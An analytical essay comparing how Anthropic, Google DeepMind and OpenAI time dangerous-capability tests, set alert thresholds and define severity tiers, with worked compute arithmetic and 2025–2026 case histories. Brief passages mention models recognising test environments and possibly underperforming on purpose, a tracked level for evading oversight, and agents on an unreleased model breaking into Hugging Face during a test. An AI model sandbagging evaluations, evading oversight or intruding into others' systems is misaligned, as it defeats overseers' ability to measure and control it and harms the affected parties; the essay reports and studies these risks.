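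When Anthropic published the new policy, one critic objected to its promise to test models "routinely" because the text set no date for the preliminary check. The critic thought a plain commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months would have been stronger. The staff member quoted above replied that the policy already contained that commitment. Another reader pointed out that the policy seemed to specify when a comprehensive assessment became due but not when it had to be complete. The critic accepted that Anthropic surely intended to test at least every six months, but wanted wording that an outsider could hold it to.

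The critic's reading fits the text better. A developer could go six months without a comprehensive assessment of a model, wait for the preliminary check, and then spend another month or so testing, all without a clear breach. A firmer rule would set one deadline for starting the assessment and another for finishing it.

The same critic raised a harder problem. Six months seemed acceptable in 2024, but once models come close to a dangerous level, releasing one based on tests of an earlier version would be uncomfortable. Testing each final model before release would solve this, but it would delay the release and give staff a reason to hurry.

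### How long each interval lasts

The multiples are easier to compare as lengths of time. If effective compute grows G-fold a year at a steady rate, the number of years it takes to rise M-fold is:

t = ln M / ln G

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Anthropic uses 9× a year as an example of ordinary progress, and 81× as an example of progress at twice that rate. At 9× a year, a fourfold rise takes ln 4 / ln 9 = 1.386 / 2.197 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. At 81× a year, every interval is half as long, because 81 is 9 squared. The table also includes the 35× a year that Anthropic estimated in its earlier policy, and the 11.8× that remains after removing its informal figure for post-training.

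| Growth in effective compute per year | Months to reach 2× | Months to reach 4× | Months to reach 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 11.8× | 3.4 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 35× | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 81× | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Where a rule also has a time limit, the next test is due when either the multiple or the time limit is reached, whichever comes first. Effective compute grows by a factor of G^(T/12) over T months, so the multiple M is reached first only if G is greater than M^(12/T). This calculation assumes that each round of tests restarts both counts, and it treats Google DeepMind's three months of fine-tuning progress as three calendar months.

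| Rule | At 9× a year | At 81× a year | Growth needed for the multiple to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2023: 4× or 3 months | Time limit, at 3 months | Time limit, at 3 months | More than 256× a year |
| OpenAI 2023: 2×, no time limit | Multiple, at 3.8 months | Multiple, at 1.9 months | Any |
| Google DeepMind 2024: 6× or 3 months | Time limit, at 3 months | Time limit, at 3 months | More than 1,296× a year |
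| Anthropic 2024: 4× or 6 months | Time limit, at 6 months | Multiple, at 3.8 months | More than 16× a year |

With steady growth, the multiples in Anthropic's first rule and Google DeepMind's would hardly ever have mattered, because three months would have passed first. Anthropic's multiple became relevant when the company extended its time limit to six months. By Anthropic's own figures, the two conditions were then closely matched. The right growth rate for this comparison is 11.8× a year, because the time limit was meant to cover post-training, and at that rate a fourfold rise takes 6.7 months.

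Growth is rarely steady, though. A large training run can take a developer through several multiples in a few weeks, so a multiple can trigger tests that a time limit would miss. If a 90-day run used the same methods as the last fully tested model, proceeded at constant speed and ended with 16 times that model's compute, it would pass the old model's compute on about day 6. Under a 2× rule, the developer would then test on days 11, 23, 45 and 90, and under a 4× rule, on days 23 and 90. Under a 6× rule, it would test once, on day 34, and the finished model would have 2.7 times as much compute as the version tested. Under a three-month limit, it might not test any version before the run ended. These dates are approximate, because a half-trained model may do worse than a finished one that used the same compute.

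Shorter intervals also leave less time between tests. If a comprehensive assessment takes a month and effective compute grows 81× a year, a 2× rule requires a new assessment every 1.9 months, so staff would spend more than half their time on assessments. Effective compute also grows during each test, by 1.2× a month at the slower rate and 1.4× at the faster one. If a test starts at 4×, the developer's newest model could be at 4.8× or 5.8× by the time it ends. The 2× interval that Anthropic suggests for more dangerous models would therefore mean the most work for testers when each test matters most. It would be practical only with much faster tests or slower training.

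### How the multiples disappeared

OpenAI dropped its multiple in April 2025, when it replaced the beta with version 2 of its framework. OpenAI now ties testing mainly to deployment. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that the company's existing safeguards do not already address. OpenAI's examples include:

- every frontier model that it plans to release;
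- any agent, even one for internal use only, that substantially advances the frontier of capability;
- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it;
- a small update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

The last example is hard to apply because staff need a test to discover that a gain is unexpectedly large. OpenAI's two-stage procedure partly solves this problem. Every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations" before deployment, and the Safety Advisory Group can then ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The group also decides unclear cases.

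OpenAI comes closest to explaining the change when it says it needs evaluations that can keep up with the more frequent releases that reasoning advances allow. If new abilities depend less on large training runs than they did, effective compute is a worse guide to when they will appear, but OpenAI does not draw that inference. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, OpenAI promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates its models. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the text does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations.

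The new scope is clearer than "non-trivial capability change", since outsiders can usually see a release. But OpenAI gave up its general promise to test during training. It now tests a checkpoint only if its forecasts suggest a model could pose a severe risk before release.

The law has brought back a time limit. In its separate legal framework, OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI does not commit to running lighter tests, but says it "may" do so when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed.

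Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, no longer included the multiple. Staff instead ask whether a model version's gains undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks. This is a better question than whether compute has risen sixfold, because it concerns danger directly. But two careful people could answer it differently, and the old rule at least gave them a specific number to debate.

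Of the two companies whose dates of change are clear, Anthropic kept its 4× rule longer, until February 2026. The rule's replacement had begun to emerge earlier, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 and promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic made the promise because ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research had come to depend on more subjective assessments than the company would have liked.

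### The timing of Risk Reports

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and doesn't have to publish a separate one when it releases a model. Each report covers all the models it has released, and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. For each model, Anthropic must document the capability evaluations and safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

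Between reports, two events require an "off-cycle" analysis of a single model. Anthropic first defined these events in February 2026 and had changed both definitions by July.

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | The model is significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report | The model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public |
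| Internal use | Within 30 days of finding that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of public models, in any of the policy's risk areas | Within 30 days of finding that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed in public |

Under the new wording on public releases, the baseline moves more often. In February, new models were compared with the latest Risk Report, so gains added up until the next one appeared. Now a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, can also set the baseline if it analyses the relevant risks. Several modest improvements in a row, each with its own card, might therefore never count as a significant gain. The loss of scrutiny is limited, since each card would analyse the risks and the next Risk Report would cover all the models together.

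The change for internal models leaves a clearer gap. In February the 30-day rule also covered risks from chemical and biological weapons. It no longer does, so Anthropic could have an internal model that was much better at helping to design such a weapon without having to produce an off-cycle analysis until it released the model. The change has some logic, because outsiders cannot misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it.

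Anthropic also gave itself more time to prepare each report. Since July, a Risk Report has described Anthropic's models as they were on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted the reports to be more thorough than it expects system cards to be, without having to add last-minute developments. If it released a model just after one coverage date, the first Risk Report to cover that model could therefore come almost seven months later, unless an off-cycle analysis came sooner. In seven months, effective compute would grow 3.6× at the slower of Anthropic's example rates and 13× at the faster one.

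### What a number was worth

The old multiples were less exact than they looked, and outsiders could not have checked them. A phrase such as "significantly more capable" at least lets staff count gains from reasoning, tools and fine-tuning. The 2026 rules also lead to regular public documents about all of Anthropic's released models, whereas a test under the 2023 rule might have led only to an internal report.

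The numbers did help the company catch its own failures. Anthropic could admit to being three days late because its rule contained a date. Nobody could measure a delay that precisely if the rule depended on judging a model "significantly more capable". The multiple also gave staff a reason to test in the middle of a training run, before a dangerous model was complete. Anthropic's present timing rules apply only to models it has released or uses internally, so they don't cover a model still in training.

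A calendar rule keeps much of what was useful in the numerical thresholds, and other governments could verify it most easily, since anyone can see whether a report has arrived on time. Its drafters would still need to estimate how fast models are improving. To keep growth between tests below 4×, they could allow seven months if effective compute grows 9× a year, but only three if it grows 81×. A six-month interval would allow 3× growth at the slower rate and 9× at the faster one. Because the pace can change quickly, they would do better to assume a high rate, or to shorten the interval automatically when progress speeds up.

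A notification rule would also have to specify when its time limit begins. In Anthropic's 2024 procedure, the month allowed for testing began when a model became notably more capable, even if no one had noticed the change. The 30 days in its present rule begin when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, and the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. In a notification rule, the same wording would let a developer postpone notification by delaying the determination. The time limit could instead begin at an event that leaves a record, such as the end of a training run or the first day on which staff use the model.

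## Setting an alert below the dangerous level

A developer's models keep improving between rounds of testing, however often it tests. If it starts work on safeguards only when a test shows a dangerous ability, the model may already have had that ability for weeks, and the safeguards will take more time to build. An alert threshold is a test result set below the capability threshold, so that staff can start preparing sooner. Google DeepMind has planned for these early warnings since the first version of its framework, and since 2025 it has reported several models that reached an alert threshold.

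### From an attack to an alert

Google's staff begin with a threat pathway, a plausible chain of events through which a model could contribute to severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how they did this for cyberattacks. They studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and computer worms, and split each into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. For each attack, one or two experts estimated the cost of each stage, and Google estimated how much of that stage AI could foreseeably automate.

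Google derives a critical capability level, or CCL, from the pathway. This is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm through that pathway if nobody added safeguards. In version 2 of Google's framework, a model reached the CCL called Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it could cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold compared with the AI tools of 2024. This level is hard to reach because help with one stage of an attack leaves the cost of the others unchanged. Suppose that writing attack software makes up 60% of an attack's cost. A model that did this work for free would cut the total cost only 2.5-fold. To reach a tenfold cut, it would also have to remove three-quarters of the remaining cost.

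Early-warning evaluations test for the abilities on the pathway. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that model family, describes a "key skills" test of 48 challenges from an outside vendor, covering reconnaissance, building attack tools, using common tools and staying hidden. In each challenge, the model must break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The difficulty ranges from college student level to experienced professional level.

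Google then chooses an alert threshold, a result at which a later model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. If a model stays below it, Google considers models developed before that assessment unlikely to reach the CCL. This reasoning holds only if ability grows fairly smoothly, which Google calls an "approximate continuity assumption". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for a later system, states more firmly that if a model is below the alert threshold, the company "can assume" that models developed before the next round will not reach the CCL.

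Once a model reaches an alert threshold, staff and, where needed, outside experts assess how close it is to the CCL and write a response plan. Most plans include the deployment safeguards and security for model weights meant for the CCL.

Testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons is harder than testing whether it can help with hacking. Google uses multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions that experts grade, and attempts by experts to extract dangerous help. The multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack, so they give better evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) examines studies of how much models help people with these weapons. It finds that developers'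 frameworks largely require that the users be non-experts, that the help enable reliable production and use of a weapon, and that the model give expert-level instruction with a material effect. Each of these phrases needs a measurable definition before anyone can set an alert below the level they describe.

### How the wording changed

| Version of Google's framework | Condition for an alert | What the margin must cover | What may follow |
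|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (May 2024) | The model "passes" a set of early-warning evaluations | A 6× rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | A response plan. If safeguards are not ready, a hold on development or deployment, or extra steps such as more precise tests |
| 2 (February 2025) | The model reaches an "alert threshold" | Progress until staff next run the evaluations | A response plan, which may include a hold. If the model is far from the CCL, additional assessments |
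| 3 (September 2025) | As before, though for AI research the alert may rest on Google's own rate of progress | Progress until the next risk assessment | A response plan. If the model is far from the CCL, additional assessments |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The threshold may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information | Progress until the next critical capability assessment | A response plan. If the risk is acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, Google may change the alert threshold |

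Version 3.1 therefore keeps the alert threshold but does not specify the size of the margin. Its glossary places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, whereas the Gemini 2.5 report placed them "significantly below". Google may not have meant to narrow the margin, and neither phrase quantifies it.

The response has become less specific too. Google wrote in 2024 that it would stop deployment or development, or take extra steps, if a model passed the tests before safeguards were ready. Versions 3 and 3.1 describe response plans without mentioning stopping. Google instead sets conditions for accepting the risk of a model that has reached the CCL. For misuse, these require adequate safeguards before an external release, but development can continue if the weights are secure enough.

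Google has also changed the levels above the alerts. In September 2025 it replaced the tenfold saving in its cyber CCL with help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the severity of an outcome weighted by its likelihood. Google changed the CBRN level in the same way, replacing a substantial increase in a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties with additional expected harm in set scenarios. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company wanted its CCLs to identify the threats that warrant the strictest treatment. An alert threshold has meaning only in relation to its CCL, so each redefinition changes what an alert means.

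Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, or TCLs, to help Google spot less extreme risks sooner. There are two:

- **CBRN uplift:** the model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do "significant but not severe harm".
- **Stealth and situational awareness:** the model understands its own setting and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without more safeguards, Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control.

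A model at a TCL could already do significant harm without new safeguards, whereas a model at an alert threshold may not need them yet. Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards at both TCLs and CCLs, but only a CCL also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google uses early-warning evaluations for both kinds of level but defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so a model could reach a TCL without triggering an earlier alert. Google also does not explain the boundary between significant and severe harm.

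The stealth level's wording almost matches that of a CCL from version 2, so Google has moved an existing level to a lower tier. This does not necessarily weaken protection. In version 3, Google treated its misalignment levels as exploratory and attached no conditions to them. A model at the new TCL must undergo periodic risk assessments, which also cover risky uses inside the company.

### The alerts Google has reported

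When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the framework in May 2024, it described the risks as beyond the reach of existing models. The first alert came in mid-2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges in the key-skills test, 14 of the 28 medium ones and 7 of the 8 easy ones. Google concluded that a revision of the model within the next few months might reach the cyber CCL, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. No model reached the CCL in the additional tests.

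Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reported two alerts. Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once, still reached the cyber alert threshold, although it solved only 4 of the 12 hard challenges. Google had made some of the challenges more realistic and therefore harder, which also lowered older models' scores.

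Deep Think's other alert was for CBRN weapons, and it depended mainly on expert judgement. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific attack scenarios. They estimated how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time it would save. They judged that, compared with web searches, the model gave substantial help with some parts of an attack. Google published no numerical result, and at first it could not tell whether the model had reached the CCL. After its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed an internal safety case, Google released Deep Think with measures to block dangerous answers, monitor use and disable abusive accounts. By November, after further analysis, Google had concluded that the model was below the CCL.

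Gemini 3 Pro then solved 11 of the 12 hard cyber challenges. It used unintended shortcuts in two of them, but Google's experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. Google had expected the test to become too easy, so it prepared 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of these from start to finish, and Google judged it to be below the CCL.

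| Model and date | Domain | Evidence | Google's response | CCL reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mid-2025 | Cyber | 6 of 12 hard challenges | More frequent tests; faster work on safeguards | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Cyber | 4 of 12, after Google made some harder | Safeguards; continued frequent tests | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | CBRN | Judgement of 15 experts; no published score | Extra safeguards and a safety case | Undecided at release; later judged no |
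| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Cyber | 11 of 12; 0 of 13 on the new set | Continued safeguards | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Cyber | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro; no published score | Additional tests; continued safeguards | No |

In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold under version 3 of its framework, which it considered better calibrated to real-world harm. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well as Deep Think on the biology tests whose results Google discussed, scoring significantly better on one set of laboratory questions and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. The alert therefore probably ended more because Google changed the measure than because the model changed.

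Google had some grounds for the new measure. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time and gave too little detail for an attacker to act on. Google also drew on preliminary results from a randomised laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices worked with AI models or the internet alone. But when a developer redefines the danger and the alert disappears in the same report, outsiders also need the result under the old definition.

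The cyber record is similarly hard to interpret. The alert came at least eight months before any model that Google judged to be at the CCL, so it may have given plenty of warning or been too sensitive. The record doesn't show which, because Google rewrote the cyber CCL in between.

Google released its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, in autumn 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the tracked and critical levels for CBRN. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that the first users were selected cyber defenders and that Google credited the model with finding a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. The restricted launch suggests strong cyber abilities but does not show whether the model had reached the alert threshold or the CCL.

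### How large the margin should be

A safety margin has to cover everything that could carry a model from just below the alert to the dangerous level before the next result arrives. In units of effective compute, the condition is:

M × E ≤ B

B is the margin, the factor by which effective compute must rise to get from the alert threshold to the capability threshold. M is the growth in effective compute before the next result. E is the gain from better elicitation methods that the testers did not use but someone might apply in the meantime, expressed as the training compute that would bring the same improvement. M and E multiply because a better method can be applied to a better model.

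Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a new test at 4× and aimed for a margin of 6×. That leaves E no larger than 6 / 4, or 1.5×, which also had to cover growth during testing. With growth of 9× a year, a month-long round of testing would raise M to 4.8 and leave 1.25× for elicitation. With growth of 81× a year, it would leave 1.04×.

These are worst cases, in which a large training run uses up the whole 4× interval. Anthropic also had a three-month limit. At a steady 9× a year, effective compute would have grown only 1.7× in that time, leaving about 3.5× for elicitation.

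Most of the post-training enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied gave gains larger than either figure on suitable benchmarks. They estimated a ninefold gain from step-by-step prompting, which some of Anthropic's early tests did not use. On a task where prompting brings that gain, leaving it out of the test would have used up the entire 6× margin before the model grew at all.

A good test needs a smaller margin, because a gain counts towards E only if the testers missed it. If they already use the best known prompts, tools and fine-tuning, the margin has to cover only what people invent before the next round of tests. At Anthropic's informal estimate of 3× a year, such improvements would amount to 1.3× over three months and 1.7× over six. An allowance of 1.5× would then be enough for three months but not six, provided training paused during the tests.

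The table shows the margin that different assumptions require.

| Growth before the next result (M) | Elicitation gain of 1.5× | Gain of 3× | Gain of 5× | Gain of 9× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 10× | 18× |
| 4× | 6× | 12× | 20× | 36× |
| 6× | 9× | 18× | 30× | 54× |

Google's first framework also left a gap. Its tests were meant to give a warning before a model came within 6× in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL. But a model could make nearly both gains before the next round of tests. If three months of fine-tuning are worth 1.3×, the combined gain would be about 7.9×, more than the 6× the tests allowed for.

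A very wide margin also has drawbacks. At growth of 9× a year, a 36× margin would set off the alert about 20 months before the model reached the threshold, compared with 10 months for a 6× margin. Many harmless models would trigger it, and staff might come to treat alerts as routine. Improving elicitation is usually better than widening the margin, because it reduces E without making the alert go off earlier.

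In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its fixed 6× margin with the informal forecasts in its comprehensive assessments. It explained that the tests in one risk domain had not been designed for a 6× margin, and that the science of evaluation could not support so precise a figure. This explanation is credible, since the required margin varies from 3× to 54× in the table above. But the uncertainty was a reason to publish a range with its assumptions, because outsiders can examine less in an informal forecast than in a number, even a doubtful one.

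### Whether a test score can show distance

To convert a chosen margin into a test score, staff need a curve that relates scores to effective compute. Suppose again that each fourfold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, and that a model at the dangerous level would solve 50% of the challenges. A 6× margin then puts the alert at 22%, a 12× margin at 14% and a 36× margin at 7%. On a 12-challenge test, that means solving about 2.6, 1.7 and 0.9 challenges, so one lucky success could make the difference between a 6× margin and a 12× one.

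The curve may also be steeper. If each fourfold increase in effective compute multiplied the odds of success by ten, a 6× margin would put the alert at a 5% success rate, where a short test would often record no successes. Developers can estimate the slope only from models that solve some challenges and fail others, and such models may be available only briefly.

Google's cyber tests show how quickly this can happen. By mid-2025, two older sets of challenges were too easy for the Gemini 2.5 models and a third was too hard, so none of the three gave much information about progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 challenges in the easiest set and 1 of 13 in the hardest. Only the key-skills test still separated the new models from the old. Within about five months, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of that test's 12 hard challenges but none of the 13 in its harder replacement. These scores show that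 the first test is now too easy for the model and the second still too hard, but they don't measure how far the model is from the CCL.

End-to-end tests can also make steady progress look sudden. Google's new challenges may require reconnaissance, a first break-in, a search of the network and a second break-in. If a model has an independent 50% chance of success at each of four stages, it completes the whole attack in 6% of attempts. At 80% per stage it completes 41%, and at 95% it completes 81%. A developer could see the improvement earlier by recording how many stages the model finished instead of counting only complete attacks.

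The number of attempts also affects the results, because Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds even once. A model with a 2% chance per attempt has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 64% in 50 and 78% in 75. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts and some earlier models as few as 10. It also added tools, including web search. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this prevents a strict comparison between generations, but prioritizes measuring the newest model accurately. That is the right priority for safety, but it makes the curve used to set a margin harder to fit. Retesting one older model with the new methods would show how much of a gain came from the methods.

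A model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose, and its score would then make it seem further below the dangerous level than it is. Google found several transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro realised that it was in an artificial environment, but no examples of deliberate underperformance.

At Google, cybersecurity experts review the test results before deciding whether a model has reached the CCL, and the CBRN alert for Deep Think came chiefly from expert assessment. Test scores can support such a judgement by showing that a model has entered a range where danger is plausible, but the evidence so far does not justify assuming that 6× corresponds to a fixed score.

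### What outsiders can check

Google reports when a model reaches an alert threshold but usually not where the threshold lies. Readers can infer that solving 6 of 12 hard challenges was enough to trigger the original cyber alert, but 4 or 5 might also have been enough. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, the average score relative to a good human solution rose from 0.96 for Deep Think to 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google reported that all three models were below the alert threshold. It had set the threshold above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge, and AI systems handle such tasks especially well. That is a reasonable argument, but unless Google publishes the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the next model will cross it or whether Google has moved it.

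Google withholds the details of its threat scenarios for CBRN weapons to prevent misuse. That concern hardly applies to the pass mark on a hacking test. Publishing the mark is also unlikely to tempt a developer to stop just short of it, because the developer already knows its own mark.

The company also sets the alert thresholds and interprets the results. Under version 3.1, it can change a threshold after a model has reached it, if the risk remains acceptable and the CCL is still distant. A threshold that triggers an alert too early does need adjusting, but a developer could guard against changes made for convenience by recording the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change before it tests the next model.

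Google's main answer to the charge that it judges itself is external testing. Independent groups choose their own methods, and Google compares their findings with its own. But these groups tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than the final one, and Google's experts decided how serious the findings were and whether they crossed a CCL. For Gemini 3 Pro, the groups again tested an earlier version, which Google judged to be similar in ability to the final model. Outside testers can challenge Google's conclusions, but they don't set the alert or decide whether a model has reached it.

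Disclosure is the weakest part of the design. In its 2024 framework, Google said it was exploring whether to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model met the evaluation thresholds. The disclosure clause in version 3.1 covers only unmitigated risks from models at a CCL, so it would not have covered any of the alerts in the table.

Google has published these alerts anyway, and Google DeepMind states on its website that its safety reports contain full results and its model cards contain summaries. However, Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, in apparent violation of its public commitments. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert told Fortune that it was "meager" and "worrisome". Since these documents accompany or follow a release, they give no early warning about a model that only Google's staff use. Under the framework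 alone, such a model could reach an alert threshold without any government hearing of it.

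## Defining severity tiers: OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Google uses alert thresholds to give its staff time to prepare before a model reaches a single dangerous level. OpenAI has two such levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it makes known kinds of severe harm much easier to cause, and Critical when it could make an unprecedented kind possible. Having a lower tier did not ensure that OpenAI was ready for the higher one. When it found in August 2026 that its model Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, it still had much of its response to work out.

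### From four levels to two

The first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI planned to keep a scorecard with two ratings for each area, one before safeguards and one after. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

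Staff would obtain the second rating by rerunning the dangerous-capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. This could understate the risk, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests scores low even if a determined user could get past the refusals with a jailbreak. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" when it rewrote the framework in April 2025, and it split the assessment into two reports. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do without refusals, and the Safeguards Report covers how well the protections work. The tier now depends only on capability, which suits a notification rule because stronger safeguards don't lower a model's rating.

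OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no part in its day-to-day work under the framework. But medium had been the highest level at which it could release a model. The 2025 version replaces that limit with a requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The new version also gives five criteria for deciding which abilities to track. There must be a plausible path from the ability to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must involve death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

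Three areas meet all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion does not, so OpenAI now handles it through other policies. Nuclear and radiological weapons became a "research category", partly because OpenAI cannot fully study them without classified information. A company has good reason to track only what it can test. But a treaty that copied the criteria would leave out nuclear weapons, even though some governments are better placed than any company to test for that danger.

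At High, OpenAI requires security controls during development and, for biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misaligned actions before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An appendix describes possible safeguards for High over several pages but has no equivalent for Critical.

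### High beside Critical in cybersecurity

Under the 2025 definitions, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets. It is Critical if, with no human involved, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits that use them to break in. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

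A High model thus strengthens capabilities attackers already have, while a Critical one could break into systems that skilled teams have spent years protecting. The table shows how OpenAI changed both definitions between versions.

| Version | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Finds high-value flaws in hardened targets and shows that they can be exploited, without human help; or carries out whole operations from a detailed plan | Develops zero-day exploits of every severity in all software, without human help; or devises and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal |
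| April 2025 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets; or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Develops zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, without human help; or devises and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal |

Both tiers became easier to reach. The change to High improved safety because safeguards now start earlier. But the old High described a level of capability between the two current tiers, which OpenAI could have kept as a middle level. A model at that level can find serious flaws in some hardened targets and show that they are exploitable, but can't do so across many critical systems.

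In biology, OpenAI removed one criterion for its Critical tier. The 2023 version counted a model as Critical if it enabled "anyone" to create a known biological or chemical threat. In the 2025 version, help with known threats counts as High, and Critical requires either help with novel threats or the ability to complete the whole engineering process using laboratory equipment. A model that let a beginner make a known pathogen would therefore drop from Critical to High.

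### Four weeks in August and September 2026

OpenAI had rated models High in cybersecurity since February 2026 and was already tightening its security when the question of Astra arose. During a hacking test, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had switched off its usual production safeguards for the test.

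On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for dangerous or misaligned actions.

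OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Many other Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. Under the new monitoring rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

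OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experiments stayed on hold. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing its doubts. Only a small group of testers could at first use the most advanced cybersecurity functions, with a programme for defenders to follow.

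Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety, and notes that its framework had committed it to a pause at Critical. According to OpenAI's September account, the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to give the company time to harden its training systems. The company told reporters that the incident had added urgency but that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. The rating and the incident both gave OpenAI reason to pause, so it is unclear how much development it would have paused because of the rating alone.

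It is also debatable whether OpenAI did "halt further development", as the framework requires. The company stopped some training and let other work continue under stricter controls. One defence is that the framework allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and that the company did this job by job. On a stricter reading, all development of Astra should have stopped until a complete standard for Critical existed. The framework's text doesn't settle which reading is right.

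### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI based its rating on benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

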